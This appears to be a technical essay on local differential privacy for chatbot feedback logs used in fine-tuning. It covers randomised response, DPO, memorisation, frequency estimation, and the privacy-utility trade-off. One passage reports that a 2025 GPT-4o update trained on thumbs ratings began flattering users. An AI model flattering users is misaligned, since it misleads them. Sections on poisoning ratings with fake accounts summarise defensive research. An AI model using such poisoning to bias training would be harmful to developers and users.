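# Local differential privacy for user feedback used in fine-tuning: protection against memorisation and cost in model quality

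## What a feedback log holds and what privacy is meant to stop

In local differential privacy, each person's device adds randomness to an answer before sending it, so the collector cannot be sure of the true answer. One possible use is for the feedback people give to chatbots. Companies store this feedback and use it for fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model a little further on a smaller, more selected set of text. A thumbs up or thumbs down is easy to randomise. The device sends the opposite answer a known fraction of the time, and the errors average out over many users.

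This hides the rating but not the words the user typed, which the company stores beside it. A model trained on those words may later repeat them. Protecting them requires adding noise either to the text itself, which tends to ruin it, or during training, when the company has already read everything. Most of what follows depends on this difference between one bit of rating and a page of text.

### One entry in the log

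A feedback log records a user's prompt, the model's response or responses, and the user's rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one used at Meta. Each training example held up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a single bit for whether the user had put a heart on that response. Users do this for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers recorded the absence of a heart as a 0, so even people who never used the button have 0s recorded as their ratings.

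In an invented example, a user writes, "This is Ingrid Halloran, 555-0142. I started lithium in March and now my hands shake too much to hold a cup. Write a message asking my clinic to call me." The model drafts a polite message that does not ask whether the shaking could be a warning sign, and she presses thumbs down. The prompt in this log entry contains a name, a phone number, a drug and a symptom. The response repeats the name and number, although a machine wrote it, and the rating is one bit.

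When a user gives Claude a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, along with any custom styles or preferences, according to its article *Is my data used for model training?*. Files from connected services such as Google Drive are not included unless the user has pasted their contents into the chat. Anthropic separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it, and may train models on it. Anthropic does not train on business customers' chats by default, but rating a response releases the conversation in the same way.

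OpenAI has a similar rule for ChatGPT. Users can opt out of training, but if they rate a response, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation around it, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* sets no separate retention period for feedback. Saved chats stay until the user deletes them, and OpenAI then permanently deletes them within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and unlinked them from the account, or has to keep them for security or legal reasons. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, people who have switched off the setting that saves their activity still send Google their last 24 hours of chats, including uploads, when they submit feedback, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years.

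So when a user who has opted out rates a conversation, she gives permission for its text to be used. Randomising the rating bit does not change this. It also does not hide that she gave a rating, since this log contains only rated conversations.

### How the log reaches the model

The simplest use of a log is imitation, in which the company keeps conversations that users liked and trains the model to produce the same responses, word by word, after the same prompts. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a more elaborate form for Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They take conversations from user traffic, generate several new responses to each, score them, and train on the best one if its score clears a threshold. Models that predict whether the user will give a thumbs up or keep chatting help select the examples. The response is new, but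 the user's conversation is still the prompt. For a later stage, the team deliberately picked prompts whose responses scored low, so a bad response doesn't keep a prompt out of training.

Another route uses a reward model, a separate model that learns from ratings to score responses. It can learn from preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a rating of which is better, or from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The language model then writes new responses, and training pushes it towards those that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter and agree with users, and thought the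 signal had probably made this worse. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* that the final stage of training reuses only the prompts, and that the rest of the stored text influences the language model indirectly, through the scores.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

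L = −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

Here x is the prompt with any earlier conversation, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the other one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the same model before this stage. Each logarithm therefore measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference copy. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps its input to the range from 0 to 1, so the loss is small when y⁺ has become more likely relative to y⁻. Training averages the loss over all the pairs.

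Ingrid's thumbs down rates only one response, so it does not make a pair. Suppose the company shows her a second draft that mentions the shaking, and she prefers it. Flipping her rating would only swap y⁺ and y⁻ in the formula, leaving x and both responses in place. If the rejected first draft contains her phone number but the second does not, a training step lowers the first draft's probability under the true rating and raises it under the flipped one, but the model trains on the number either way.

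A user's text can also enter training without her rating. Nie and colleagues show paid annotators conversations from production traffic and ask them to rank alternative responses. These rankings, which they found less noisy than users' own reactions, supply the main reward signal. Their DPO stage is small and draws mostly on internal data. In such a setup, Ingrid's words can enter training with a stranger's rating attached, and randomising her own thumbs down then protects a bit the company barely relies on. It is hard to judge how common this is elsewhere, because Anthropic and OpenAI reserve the right to train on feedback but don't state in these policies which approach they use.

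### The collector and the stranger

Ingrid may want protection from two different parties. One is the collector, meaning the company and anyone else who can get at its log. That includes staff and contractors. At Google, for example, trained reviewers read feedback together with the associated conversations. It can also include the legal system. During its dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI set aside some user data from April to September 2025 to meet legal obligations, and restricted access to a small legal and security team. The other is a stranger who never sees the log and can only prompt the finished model and read its output.

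Companies already take ordinary precautions against both. Separating the log from account details does little here, because Ingrid's name is in the prompt. Filtering the text itself does more. Nie and colleagues use rules and models to remove high-risk identifiers before annotation and training, and OpenAI also tries to reduce the personal information in its training sets. A filter would probably catch the phone number 555-0142. But it might well miss a combination of drug, month and symptom that a relative would recognise, and there is no mathematical limit on how much it can miss.

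### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is such a limit. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, give the standard definition. Let M be a procedure that involves chance, such as a training run with added noise. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set O of possible outputs,

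Pr(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

Changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, with a small extra allowance δ. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy and more noise. Jiang and colleagues show that when δ is zero, the output can shift a guesser's odds on a secret bit by a factor of at most e^ε in either direction. Someone who starts at even odds on whether Ingrid pressed thumbs up or down can reach at most 73% certainty if ε is 1. The ceiling is 95% at ε = 3 and above 99.9% at ε = 8, so at ε = 8 the guarantee gives a single bit almost no protection.

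The definition doesn't specify who runs M. In central differential privacy, a trusted collector holds the raw data and adds noise to whatever it computes or trains. The usual method for neural networks is DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence on a training step and then adds noise. This protects against the stranger, but the collector still has all the raw data. Local differential privacy adds the noise on the user's side, before the learner sees anything. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) defines it for ratings by requiring a randomiser R to satisfy the same inequality for any two possible ratings y and y′, with R(y) and R(y′) in place of M(D) and M(D′). Randomised response, which occasionally flips a rating on purpose, meets this condition.

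The definition also doesn't specify what counts as one record, and a privacy budget means little without this unit of privacy. Three choices of unit matter for feedback logs.

| Unit of privacy | What may differ between D and D′ | What the guarantee leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| One rating | Thumbs up or down on one entry | Everything Ingrid and the model wrote |
| One whole record | The prompt, responses and rating of one entry | Facts that recur across her other entries |
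| One user | All the entries from one person | What other people's entries reveal about her |

Differential privacy for the rating alone is called label differential privacy, where "label" means the answer attached to an example, as it usually does in machine learning. NIST, the US standards institute, calls a guarantee for one row of a table *event-level privacy* in its glossary.

Label differential privacy treats the prompt and the responses as public. Chowdhury and colleagues justify this by saying that prompts usually come from an existing public dataset and only the annotator's opinion is personal. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a summarisation dataset built on public Reddit posts. They also argue, fairly, that opinions need protecting, since a preference between two answers to a political question can expose a person's beliefs. Treating the prompt and responses as public is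 reasonable for research datasets but not for a feedback log, because Ingrid wrote her prompt and did not publish it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that protecting only the preference is insufficient where the prompts or responses are themselves sensitive.

Under the post-processing rule, no computation on an already private output can weaken its privacy guarantee, provided the computation does not go back to the raw data or the random choices behind the noise. If Ingrid's phone randomises her rating with ε = 1, the same bound limits what anyone can learn about that rating from the reward model, the language model and every answer the language model gives. Local protection therefore protects her rating from both the collector and a stranger who queries the model. It does not protect her text, which entered the pipeline without a guarantee.

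Composition is the rule that privacy losses add up, so two releases about the same data with budgets ε₁ and ε₂ have a total loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. If the phone reports the same rating twice, flipping a fresh coin each time at ε = 1, the total is 2. Storing one randomised rating and training on it for ten passes adds no further loss, because the later passes are post-processing.

### Memorisation and membership inference

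The stranger would do the most damage by extracting Ingrid's message from the model. Verbatim memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a passage of its training data exactly or almost exactly when suitably prompted. Pappu and colleagues test for it by splitting a training example in two, prompting the model with the first part, and comparing its most likely continuation with the second. They count a match if the normalised edit distance is at most 0.1. This distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string.

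A model can reproduce the ending of a training example without having memorised it. Any competent model will close the bracket in "range(10", for example, whether or not it has seen that line before. Pappu and colleagues therefore use a counterfactual test, which counts an example as memorised only if the model reproduces its ending and a control model that did not train on the example does not. They use one fixed control model that saw none of the test data, because training a new control for every example would take too much computation. In Ingrid's case, a continuation such as "please call me back" would not count as memorised, because the control would write it too, but one containing 555-0142 very likely would.

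Such tests are imprecise for short secrets. Pappu and colleagues exclude endings of fewer than ten tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and a bare phone number can fall below that limit. In a longer passage, the test can instead count a phone number as reproduced when it wasn't, because the model may get six of sixty characters wrong and still match, and those six could be most of the number. A memorisation rate measures how often whole passages match, so the rate for the sensitive details inside them may be higher or lower.

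The counterfactual test and the definition of differential privacy both compare training with a record to training without it. The guarantee therefore directly limits memorisation when the unit is a whole record. Suppose a model that never saw Ingrid's entry would produce her seven-digit number by chance once in ten million answers. With ε = 3 for the whole record, a model trained on the entry could produce it at most about twenty times in ten million, plus δ. If the unit is only the rating, D and D′ both contain the number, so the inequality does not limit how often the model repeats it.

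Membership inference is a more limited attack, in which the attacker already holds a record and tries to tell whether it was in the training data. The attacker typically checks whether the model assigns the text a higher probability than it would if it had not been trained on it. An estranged relative with a copy of Ingrid's message could use this to learn that she had sent it to the chatbot. A whole-record guarantee limits this attack by the same arithmetic as before. If ε = 1, δ = 0 and the starting odds are even, the relative can be at most 73% sure. Randomising her thumbs down sets no such limit, because the message is in the training data whatever rating is recorded.

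## Randomising ratings on the device and counting them across users

S. L. Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 as a way of asking people awkward questions, and social scientists have used it to ask about drug use, tax evasion and, before it was legal, abortion. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) explains the method with the question "Are you a member of the Communist party?" and two fair coins. The respondent flips the first coin out of the interviewer's sight. If it lands tails, she tells the truth. If it lands heads, she flips the second coin and answers yes or no according to the result.

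The respondent therefore gives her true answer three times in four, and a "yes" could always have come from the coin. If nobody belonged to the party, a quarter of the answers would be yes, and if everybody did, three quarters would. The interviewer can still estimate the true share of members as 2(Y − 0.25), where Y is the share who said yes.

RAPPOR is Google's software version of this survey. In the Chrome browser, it helped Google see how often unwanted programs had hijacked users' settings. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) lists two other deployments of local differential privacy: Microsoft collected application usage statistics from Windows 10, and Apple identified popular emojis. A chatbot rating is simpler than any of this data because it has only two possible values.

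### One randomised rating

For a thumbs up or down, the phone can replace the two coins with a single biased one. The phone sends the true rating with probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite rating otherwise. At ε = 1, p is about 0.731, so about 27% of ratings arrive flipped. The two-coin survey has p = 0.75, which corresponds to ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The proof that this satisfies local differential privacy is short. The collector receives either "up" or "down". The probability of "up" is p if the true rating is up and 1 − p if the true rating is down. The ratio of the two is

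p / (1 − p) = [e^ε/(1 + e^ε)] / [1/(1 + e^ε)] = e^ε

and the same holds for "down" with the ratings exchanged. Neither report is more than e^ε times as likely under one true rating as under the other, which is the definition with δ = 0. The ratio is exactly e^ε, so a phone that flipped ratings any less often would break the guarantee.

Each report therefore shifts an observer's odds by the full factor of e^ε that the guarantee allows. If 60% of all ratings are thumbs up, an observer who knows nothing else about Ingrid starts with a 40% estimate that she pressed thumbs down. At ε = 1, a "down" report raises this to 64% and an "up" report lowers it to 20%. But the collector also has her conversation, in which the model ignored a possible warning sign, and might already be 90% sure that she disliked the answer. A "down" report then raises that to 96%, and the guarantee limits only this increase,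 not what the collector infers from the conversation.

### Recovering the share of thumbs up

Let s be the true share of thumbs up. Some "up" reports come from satisfied users whose ratings arrived intact, and the rest come from dissatisfied users whose ratings the phone flipped. The expected share of "up" reports is therefore

r = s·p + (1 − s)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + s(2p − 1)

The collector puts the share it actually observed in place of r and solves for s:

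ŝ = (r − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

The estimate ŝ is unbiased, meaning that it equals s on average. *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (Wang, Blocki and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a family of local protocols and describes the correction as undoing a compression. At ε = 1, randomisation compresses the share of "up" reports into a range from 27%, when no true ratings are thumbs up, to 73%, when all are. The correction stretches this range back to 0–100% by a factor of 1/(2p − 1), about 2.16, and increases the random error by the same factor.

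The observed share of n independent reports has variance r(1 − r)/n. Multiplying by the square of the stretch and simplifying gives

Var(ŝ) = s(1 − s)/n + e^ε / (n(e^ε − 1)²)

The first term is the sampling error of any survey of n people. The second is the error added by the randomisation, which does not depend on the true share.

If 60% of 100,000 users would press thumbs up and ε = 1, the collector should receive about 43,860 true "up" reports and 10,760 flipped from "down", which together make up 54.6% of all reports. Subtracting 26.9% and dividing by 0.462 recovers 60%. The standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 0.34 percentage points, compared with 0.155 from sampling alone. A company that wants to know whether users like a new model a few points better than the old one therefore loses very little precision.

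With 500 users, the standard error is about 4.8 points. A true 60% could easily come out anywhere from 51% to 69%.

| ε | Ratings sent truthfully | Standard error, 100,000 users | Standard error, 500 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.64 points | 9.1 points |
| 1 | 73% | 0.34 points | 4.8 points |
| 2 | 88% | 0.21 points | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 98% | 0.16 points | 2.3 points |
| No randomisation | 100% | 0.155 points | 2.2 points |

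To match the precision of true ratings, the company needs about 4.8 times as many users at ε = 1 and about 17 times as many at ε = 0.5. This matters most when it divides its users into groups, such as people who write in one language or ask about medicines. Erlingsson and colleagues note that a collector may sort randomised reports by other information it holds, such as location, without weakening the guarantee for the answer itself, but each group then needs enough users of its own.

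A trusted collector could count ratings far more accurately with the same ε. It typically draws its noise from the Laplace distribution, as Wang and colleagues note. One person's rating changes the count of thumbs up by at most one, so noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε is enough, or about 1.4 users at ε = 1. Randomised response adds noise with a standard deviation of about 300 users on 100,000 phones and about 21 users on 500, while the trusted collector's noise stays at 1.4. The noise from randomised response grows with the square root of the number of phones because every phone has to add enough to hide its own answer, whereas the trusted collector adds noise only once, to the total.

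### Choosing from a list of complaints

After a thumbs down, an app might ask what went wrong and offer a menu of 32 complaints, one of which is "missed a health risk". k-ary randomised response extends the method to such menus. With d options, the phone sends the true one with probability e^ε/(e^ε + d − 1) and each of the others with probability 1/(e^ε + d − 1). The ratio of these probabilities is again e^ε, so the same proof applies.

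For a fixed ε, the phone sends the true option less often as the number of options grows. At ε = 1 with 32 options, it sends the true option only 8% of the time and each wrong option about 3% of the time. With 1,024 options, it sends the true one about once in 380 reports. For an option that few people choose, the variance of the estimated share is about (e^ε + d − 2)/(n(e^ε − 1)²), which grows linearly with the number of options.

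Randomising changes fewer answers when the scale is short. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) apply k-ary randomised response to answers from the World Values Survey, an international poll on politics, religion and gender attitudes, before fine-tuning language models on them. For a question with four options, the probability of changing the answer is 3/(e^ε + 3), or 52% at ε = 1. Their version combines a group's raw answers before randomising the result, so it still needs a trusted collector. They also point out that the method treats all wrong answers alike, ignoring their order. With star ratings, it would change one star to five as often as to two.

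RAPPOR's basic encoding avoids the crowding, so the error for a rare option no longer depends on how many options there are. The phone writes its answer as a row of bits, one for each option, with a 1 at the chosen option and 0 everywhere else. It then randomises each bit separately. Changing an answer changes two bits, one at the old choice and one at the new, so each bit gets half the privacy budget. The phone keeps each bit with probability e^(ε/2)/(1 + e^(ε/2)), or 62% at ε = 1, and flips it otherwise. With 32 complaints to choose from, a typical report contains about twelve 1s, of which at most one is real. The collector counts the 1s for each option and corrects the counts as before.

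Wang and colleagues found a small improvement. A row contains a single 1 and many 0s, so when most options are rare, false 1s cause most of the error. Their optimised version therefore uses the whole privacy budget on the 0s. It keeps the true 1 only half the time and turns each 0 into a 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). The variance for a rare option falls to 4e^ε/(n(e^ε − 1)²).

The row of bits grows with the list of options. Local hashing gives the same accuracy with a shorter message when the list is long. Each phone picks a random hash function, which sorts the options into a few buckets. At ε = 1 the best number of buckets is about four. The phone applies k-ary randomised response to the bucket that contains its answer, then sends the resulting bucket and identifies the hash function it used. The collector credits every option that the function puts in that bucket. Options that share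 a bucket under one phone's function are mostly separated under another's, so over many users the most popular options receive the most credit.

Cormode, Maddock and Maple (2021), in *Frequency Estimation under Local Differential Privacy*, compare how much computation the methods need. Local hashing is slow to decode because the collector must check every option against every report. They propose restricting phones to a small shared set of hash functions, which speeds up decoding with little loss of accuracy in their tests. Another approach replaces random hashes with a Hadamard matrix, a fixed table of +1s and −1s. The phone picks a random row, looks up the entry for the user's answer, and sends the row number and the randomised entry. The collector can then decode all the reports together with a fast transform.

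These are the standard errors for a rare complaint, with 100,000 users and ε = 1:

| Method | 32 options | 1,024 options | What the phone sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-ary randomised response | 1.05 points | 5.9 points | One option |
| Basic RAPPOR | 0.63 points | 0.63 points | One bit per option |
| Optimised bits | 0.61 points | 0.61 points | One bit per option |
| Optimised local hashing | 0.61 points | 0.61 points | A hash function and a bucket |
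| Hadamard, one bit | 0.68 points | 0.68 points | A row number and a bit |

*Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) had already shown that k-ary randomised response does best when privacy is weak and RAPPOR's encoding does best when it is strong. Wang and colleagues turned this into a rule, recommending the k-ary method when the number of options, d, is below 3e^ε + 2. This allows up to ten options at ε = 1 and up to 165 at ε = 4.

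Better algorithms can do little more to reduce the error in these counts. Pan (2026), in *Strict Optimality of Frequency and Distribution Estimation Under Local Differential Privacy*, derives the smallest total squared error that a local method can guarantee across all options. With two options, plain randomised response already achieves this minimum. With 32 options at ε = 1, the minimum is only about 8% below the error of the optimised bits, and the gap closes as the list grows. Subset Selection, in which the phone reports a random group of options that is more likely to include the true one than any other, reaches the minimum exactly. Pan recommends it for short lists and a more compact hashing method for long ones.

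### Rare complaints below the noise floor

With 100,000 users, an error of 0.61 percentage points amounts to about 600 people. If 100 users choose "missed a health risk", the estimate for that complaint might come out at 700 or at −500, and the company would have no reason to look into it. A trusted collector with the same ε could add noise of only about three people to each count, so the 100 complaints would be easy to detect.

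Erlingsson and colleagues calculated how common an answer must be before the collector can detect it reliably. At ε = ln 3, detecting an answer that 1% of users give takes a million reports. An answer that 0.1% give takes 100 million, and one that 0.01% give takes ten billion. Each tenfold drop in frequency requires a hundred times as many reports, because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. By the same calculation, the collector can detect at most about √N/10 different answers from N reports, or about a thousand from 100 million users. These figures assume the simplest encoding and answers that are all equally common, which is the most favourable case.

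In their trial on Windows computers, the team collected 186,792 reports of running programs from 10,133 machines, at ε ≈ 1.07 per report. They looked in particular for a malicious program named BADAPPLE.COM and found it, with an estimated share of 2.6%. They identified only nine other programs, all ordinary Windows tasks expected on almost every machine. The trial could not have detected programs with a share much below 1.5%.

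For chatbot feedback this is a serious limitation, since the complaints a company most needs to hear may well be rare. A dangerous answer about lithium, for example, affects few people. The limitation comes from the privacy requirement, not the encoding, because a total that moved noticeably with a single complaint would reveal who had complained. A trusted collector can hide one person's complaint by adding noise about the size of one person's contribution, whereas the combined noise added on the phones is large enough to hide hundreds of complaints.

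### Free text has no list of options

All these methods estimate how often each answer on a known list occurs. RAPPOR extends this to short strings such as web addresses and program names. The device hashes the string to a few positions in a fixed-length row of bits, called a Bloom filter, sets those bits to 1, and randomises the whole row. In the Windows trial, the row had 128 bits and each program name set two of them. Full RAPPOR adds a second round of randomisation for devices that report repeatedly.

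Many strings set the same bits, so the collector cannot reverse the hashing. It has to start from a list of candidate strings, and it can only find strings on that list. It works out which bits each candidate would set, then uses regression to find the combination of candidates that best fits the corrected bit counts. Different groups of users have different hash functions, so two strings that collide in one group probably won't in another. If the collector later thinks of a new candidate, it can rerun the analysis on the stored reports without any further loss of privacy.

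*Building a RAPPOR with the Unknown* (2015) addresses how to learn the list itself. Cao and colleagues describe one later solution, the Prefix Extending Method. A first group of users reports only the beginning of their strings, in randomised form. The collector keeps the most common beginnings, a second group reports slightly longer ones, and so on until the strings are complete. This method finds popular strings without a list, but it drops rare ones at every step.

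Ingrid's message was written once, by one person. No number of users would lift it above the noise floor, because adding users raises the floor but not her count. K-ary randomised response could not transmit it reliably either. Even four words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 make 10^16 possible messages, and at ε = 1 the phone would send the true one about three times in 10^16. A collector who had her exact message on a candidate list would already know what she wrote. Some newer systems generate candidate texts and have phones report which come closest to the user's text, but the phones never send the user's own words.

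### When some reports are false

The correction assumes that every phone really flips its coin. Someone who controls a phone, or a batch of fake accounts, can skip that step and send whichever report suits them, and the collector will stretch it like all the others. Changing one report from "down" to "up" raises the estimated number of thumbs up by

1/(2p − 1) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

At ε = 0.5 this factor is 4.08, so one dishonest answer shifts the estimate about as much as four honest ones. The factor is 2.16 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1.

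Suppose a rival controls 1,000 of the 100,000 accounts and wants the model to look bad. If the rival presses thumbs down in the app from each account and lets the app randomise the ratings, the estimate falls from 60% to 59.4%. If the rival bypasses the app and sends "down" every time, the estimate at ε = 0.5 falls to about 57.9%, a drop of more than three standard errors. Such accounts needn't cost much. Cao and colleagues cite black-market prices, now rather old, of $0.03 to $0.50 for a phone-verified Google account.

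Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, prove that this weakness is unavoidable for protocols in which users send their reports without further exchanges with the collector. Any ε-private way of reporting one bit is equivalent to randomised response followed by further processing, so an attack on randomised response works against all of them. With m dishonest users out of n, the collector cannot reliably distinguish a manipulated population split 50–50 from an honest one whose true share is higher by an amount of the order of (1/ε)(1/√n + m/n). Because privacy makes each report almost independent of the true answer, the collector has to infer large differences in the true share from small shifts in the reports, and an attacker can distort the estimate by producing a small shift.

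Dishonest users can do even more damage when the list of options is long. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Cheu and colleagues show that m dishonest users among n can shift the estimated distribution over d options by a total of m√d/(εn), and that a fraction of about ε/√d is enough to make the results useless. With 1,024 options and ε = 1, that is around 3% of users. Encoding each report with one bit per option also gives a dishonest user many bits to set. The simplest such scheme allows roughly √d times more manipulation than the best protocols, which use shared public randomness to cut each report to a single bit.

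Cao and colleagues worked out how an attacker would exploit this. To promote ten complaints at once under the optimised bits, a fake user sets all ten bits to 1 and adds enough random 1s elsewhere to make the report look normal. Under local hashing, the fake user searches for a hash function that puts all ten complaints in the same bucket. In experiments on three datasets, fake accounts making up 5% of the users pushed ten randomly chosen items into the estimated top 15, and the attack was more effective when privacy was stronger.

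The tested defences worked unevenly. Normalisation, which rescales the estimates so that none is negative and they add up to 100%, reduced the combined gain of ten promoted items from 1.58 to 0.46 under the optimised bits. The first figure can exceed 1 because uncorrected estimates need not add up to 100%. Searching for suspiciously similar reports removed nearly all the fake users and brought the gain almost to zero. Under local hashing, however, the attackers kept a gain of 0.43 against both defences together. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) reports that normalisation also fails when the attacker only wants to change the ranking. Normalisation subtracts the same number from every estimate and divides them all by another, which does not change their order.

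In *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed better detectors of fake users. Against the attack of Cao and colleagues, their detectors scored about 0.8 in most cases, compared with about 0.3 for the earlier detector, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed fakes and false accusations. They also devised a stealthier attack, in which fake users vary the number of 1s they send as honest users' phones do. This makes individual fakes difficult to identify, but a second test still detected that an attack was under way in almost every setting they tried. A simpler precaution is to have the server assign the hash functions, so that attackers cannot choose ones that help them.

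Most of this work is about finding patterns within long reports. A randomised thumbs down is a single bit with no pattern to find, so a company would have to rely on ordinary checks for fake accounts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone who lies about her opinion but otherwise follows the protocol is indistinguishable from an honest user. The same is true of any survey, but her influence is limited to one vote.

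Cheu and colleagues prefer to stop attackers from skipping the coin flip. A company could require proof that the phone is running unmodified software, or use cryptography that prevents users from controlling the noise. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) describes a design of the second kind, which relies on trusted processors. Fake users can still lie about their answers, but they can no longer send a report that counts as more than one. This loses some of the simplicity of the local approach, since users now have to trust something beyond their own phones.

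The same magnification appears when a company trains on the ratings. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) studies reward models and DPO when an adversary can set a fraction of the ratings in a preference dataset. If the adversary acts before the phones randomise, as a lying user does, the error bound contains a term for the false ratings that does not depend on ε. If the adversary acts afterwards, as a tampered app does, that term is multiplied by (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), the same 4.08 at ε = 0.5. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) also covers both cases, with an algorithm that works without being told which one applies. The bounds of Zhou and colleagues assume a simplified linear model, though their experiments with GPT-2-large, a small language model, showed the same difference between the two cases. Collecting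 more ratings shrinks the part of the bound that comes from noise in honest ratings, but not the part that comes from false ratings if their share stays the same.

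## Training on randomised ratings

Besides counting ratings, a company usually wants to use them to train a model that predicts which of two responses a user will prefer, or that writes the preferred kind more often. Ordinary training on randomised ratings produces such a model, but the model underestimates how strongly users prefer one response to another. Because the company knows the flip rate, it can remove this error on average, as it does when counting, but it again needs more ratings.

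### How flips weaken a preference

Suppose 90% of users would prefer Ingrid's second draft, which mentions the shaking, to the first. Let P be this share and q the flip rate, 1/(1 + e^ε), which is about 27% at ε = 1. As in counting, the share of reports that favour the second draft is then

P̃ = q + (1 − 2q)·P

or about 68%. Reward models and DPO usually turn such shares into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets P = σ(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two drafts. The gap between the scores is therefore the log-odds of the preference, ln(P/(1 − P)). True ratings imply a gap of 2.20, but training on the reports as they stand gives 0.78.

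The second draft still scores higher. Each report is more likely to be right than wrong, so enough of them will usually rank two responses correctly. The size of the gap in scores also matters, because training trades it off against the penalty for drifting from the reference copy. With β = 1, DPO on true ratings would make the ratio of the second draft's probability to the first's nine times what it was under the reference copy. On the randomised ratings, the ratio would be only 2.2 times what it was.

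A smaller β cannot fully compensate, because randomisation shrinks strong preferences more than weak ones. At ε = 1, a 60% preference keeps 46% of its gap, a 90% preference keeps 35%, and a 99% preference keeps 21%. The remaining gap cannot exceed ε, because the odds of a report favouring one response are at most e^ε to 1.

Label smoothing, a common remedy for unreliable ratings, makes the shrinkage worse. It trains on the weighted average (1 − q)·loss(reported) + q·loss(opposite), which keeps the model from becoming overconfident about any one rating. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) point out in *Provably Robust DPO* that this loss is biased. On average it has the same effect as randomly flipping each rating a second time with probability q, so the model learns the 90% preference as 59%.

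### A loss that corrects for the flips

The company cannot tell which ratings the phones flipped. But for each pair it can compute two losses, one with the reported rating and one with the opposite rating. It needs weights a and b for which

a·loss(reported) + b·loss(opposite)

equals, on average, the loss on the true rating. With probability 1 − q the reported rating is the true one, and otherwise the two losses change places. The average is therefore

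[(1 − q)a + q·b]·loss(true) + [q·a + (1 − q)b]·loss(false)

where loss(false) is the loss with the true rating reversed. The bracket in front of loss(true) has to equal 1 and the other has to equal 0. The solution is a = (1 − q)/(1 − 2q) and b = −q/(1 − 2q), which gives the corrected loss:

[(1 − q)·loss(reported) − q·loss(opposite)] / (1 − 2q)

At ε = 1 the weights are 1.58 and −0.58. Suppose the model currently scores the second draft one point above the first. The ordinary loss is then 0.31 for a user who prefers the second draft and 1.31 for one who prefers the first. Ingrid prefers the second. The corrected loss is −0.27 if her phone sends her true rating and 1.90 if it flips it. The phone sends the true rating 73% of the time and flips it 27% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.31, which equals the ordinary loss on her true rating.

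This correction is another form of the one used for counting. Zhou and colleagues show the connection by coding the rating as y = 1 if the user prefers the second draft and y = 0 if not. With z for the score gap, the ordinary loss is ln(1 + e^z) − y·z. The rating appears only in the term y·z, so the company can replace the true y with the unbiased estimate (y − q)/(1 − 2q), computed from the reported y. At ε = 1, a report for the second draft counts as 1.58 and a report for the first counts as −0.58.

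Natarajan and colleagues used a similar loss in 2013 to train classifiers on noisy labels. Chowdhury and colleagues, who acknowledge this earlier use, applied it to randomised preferences in their 2023 work on reward estimation. *Provably Robust DPO* applied it to DPO and showed that the same formula works for other preference losses. In that paper, ε stands for the flip rate, not the privacy budget. The paper mainly addresses accidental error, where nobody knows the flip rate and researchers have to tune it, whereas in randomised response the phone's software sets q. The correction accounts only for the flips made deliberately by the software, so if Ingrid taps the wrong draft by mistake, her mistake stays in the data.

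The correction is right only on average, and a single pair can mislead the model more than it would without the correction. In ordinary DPO, a pair pushes the scores of its two responses apart with a strength of σ(−z), where z is now the gap in favour of the reported winner. This push fades as the model's scores come to match the rating. The correction adds a constant q/(1 − 2q) to the push, which equals 1/(e^ε − 1), or 0.58 at ε = 1 and 1.54 at ε = 0.5. A flipped pair gets the same addition in the wrong direction. Over many similar pairs, the wrong pushes cancel, leaving the push from the true ratings.

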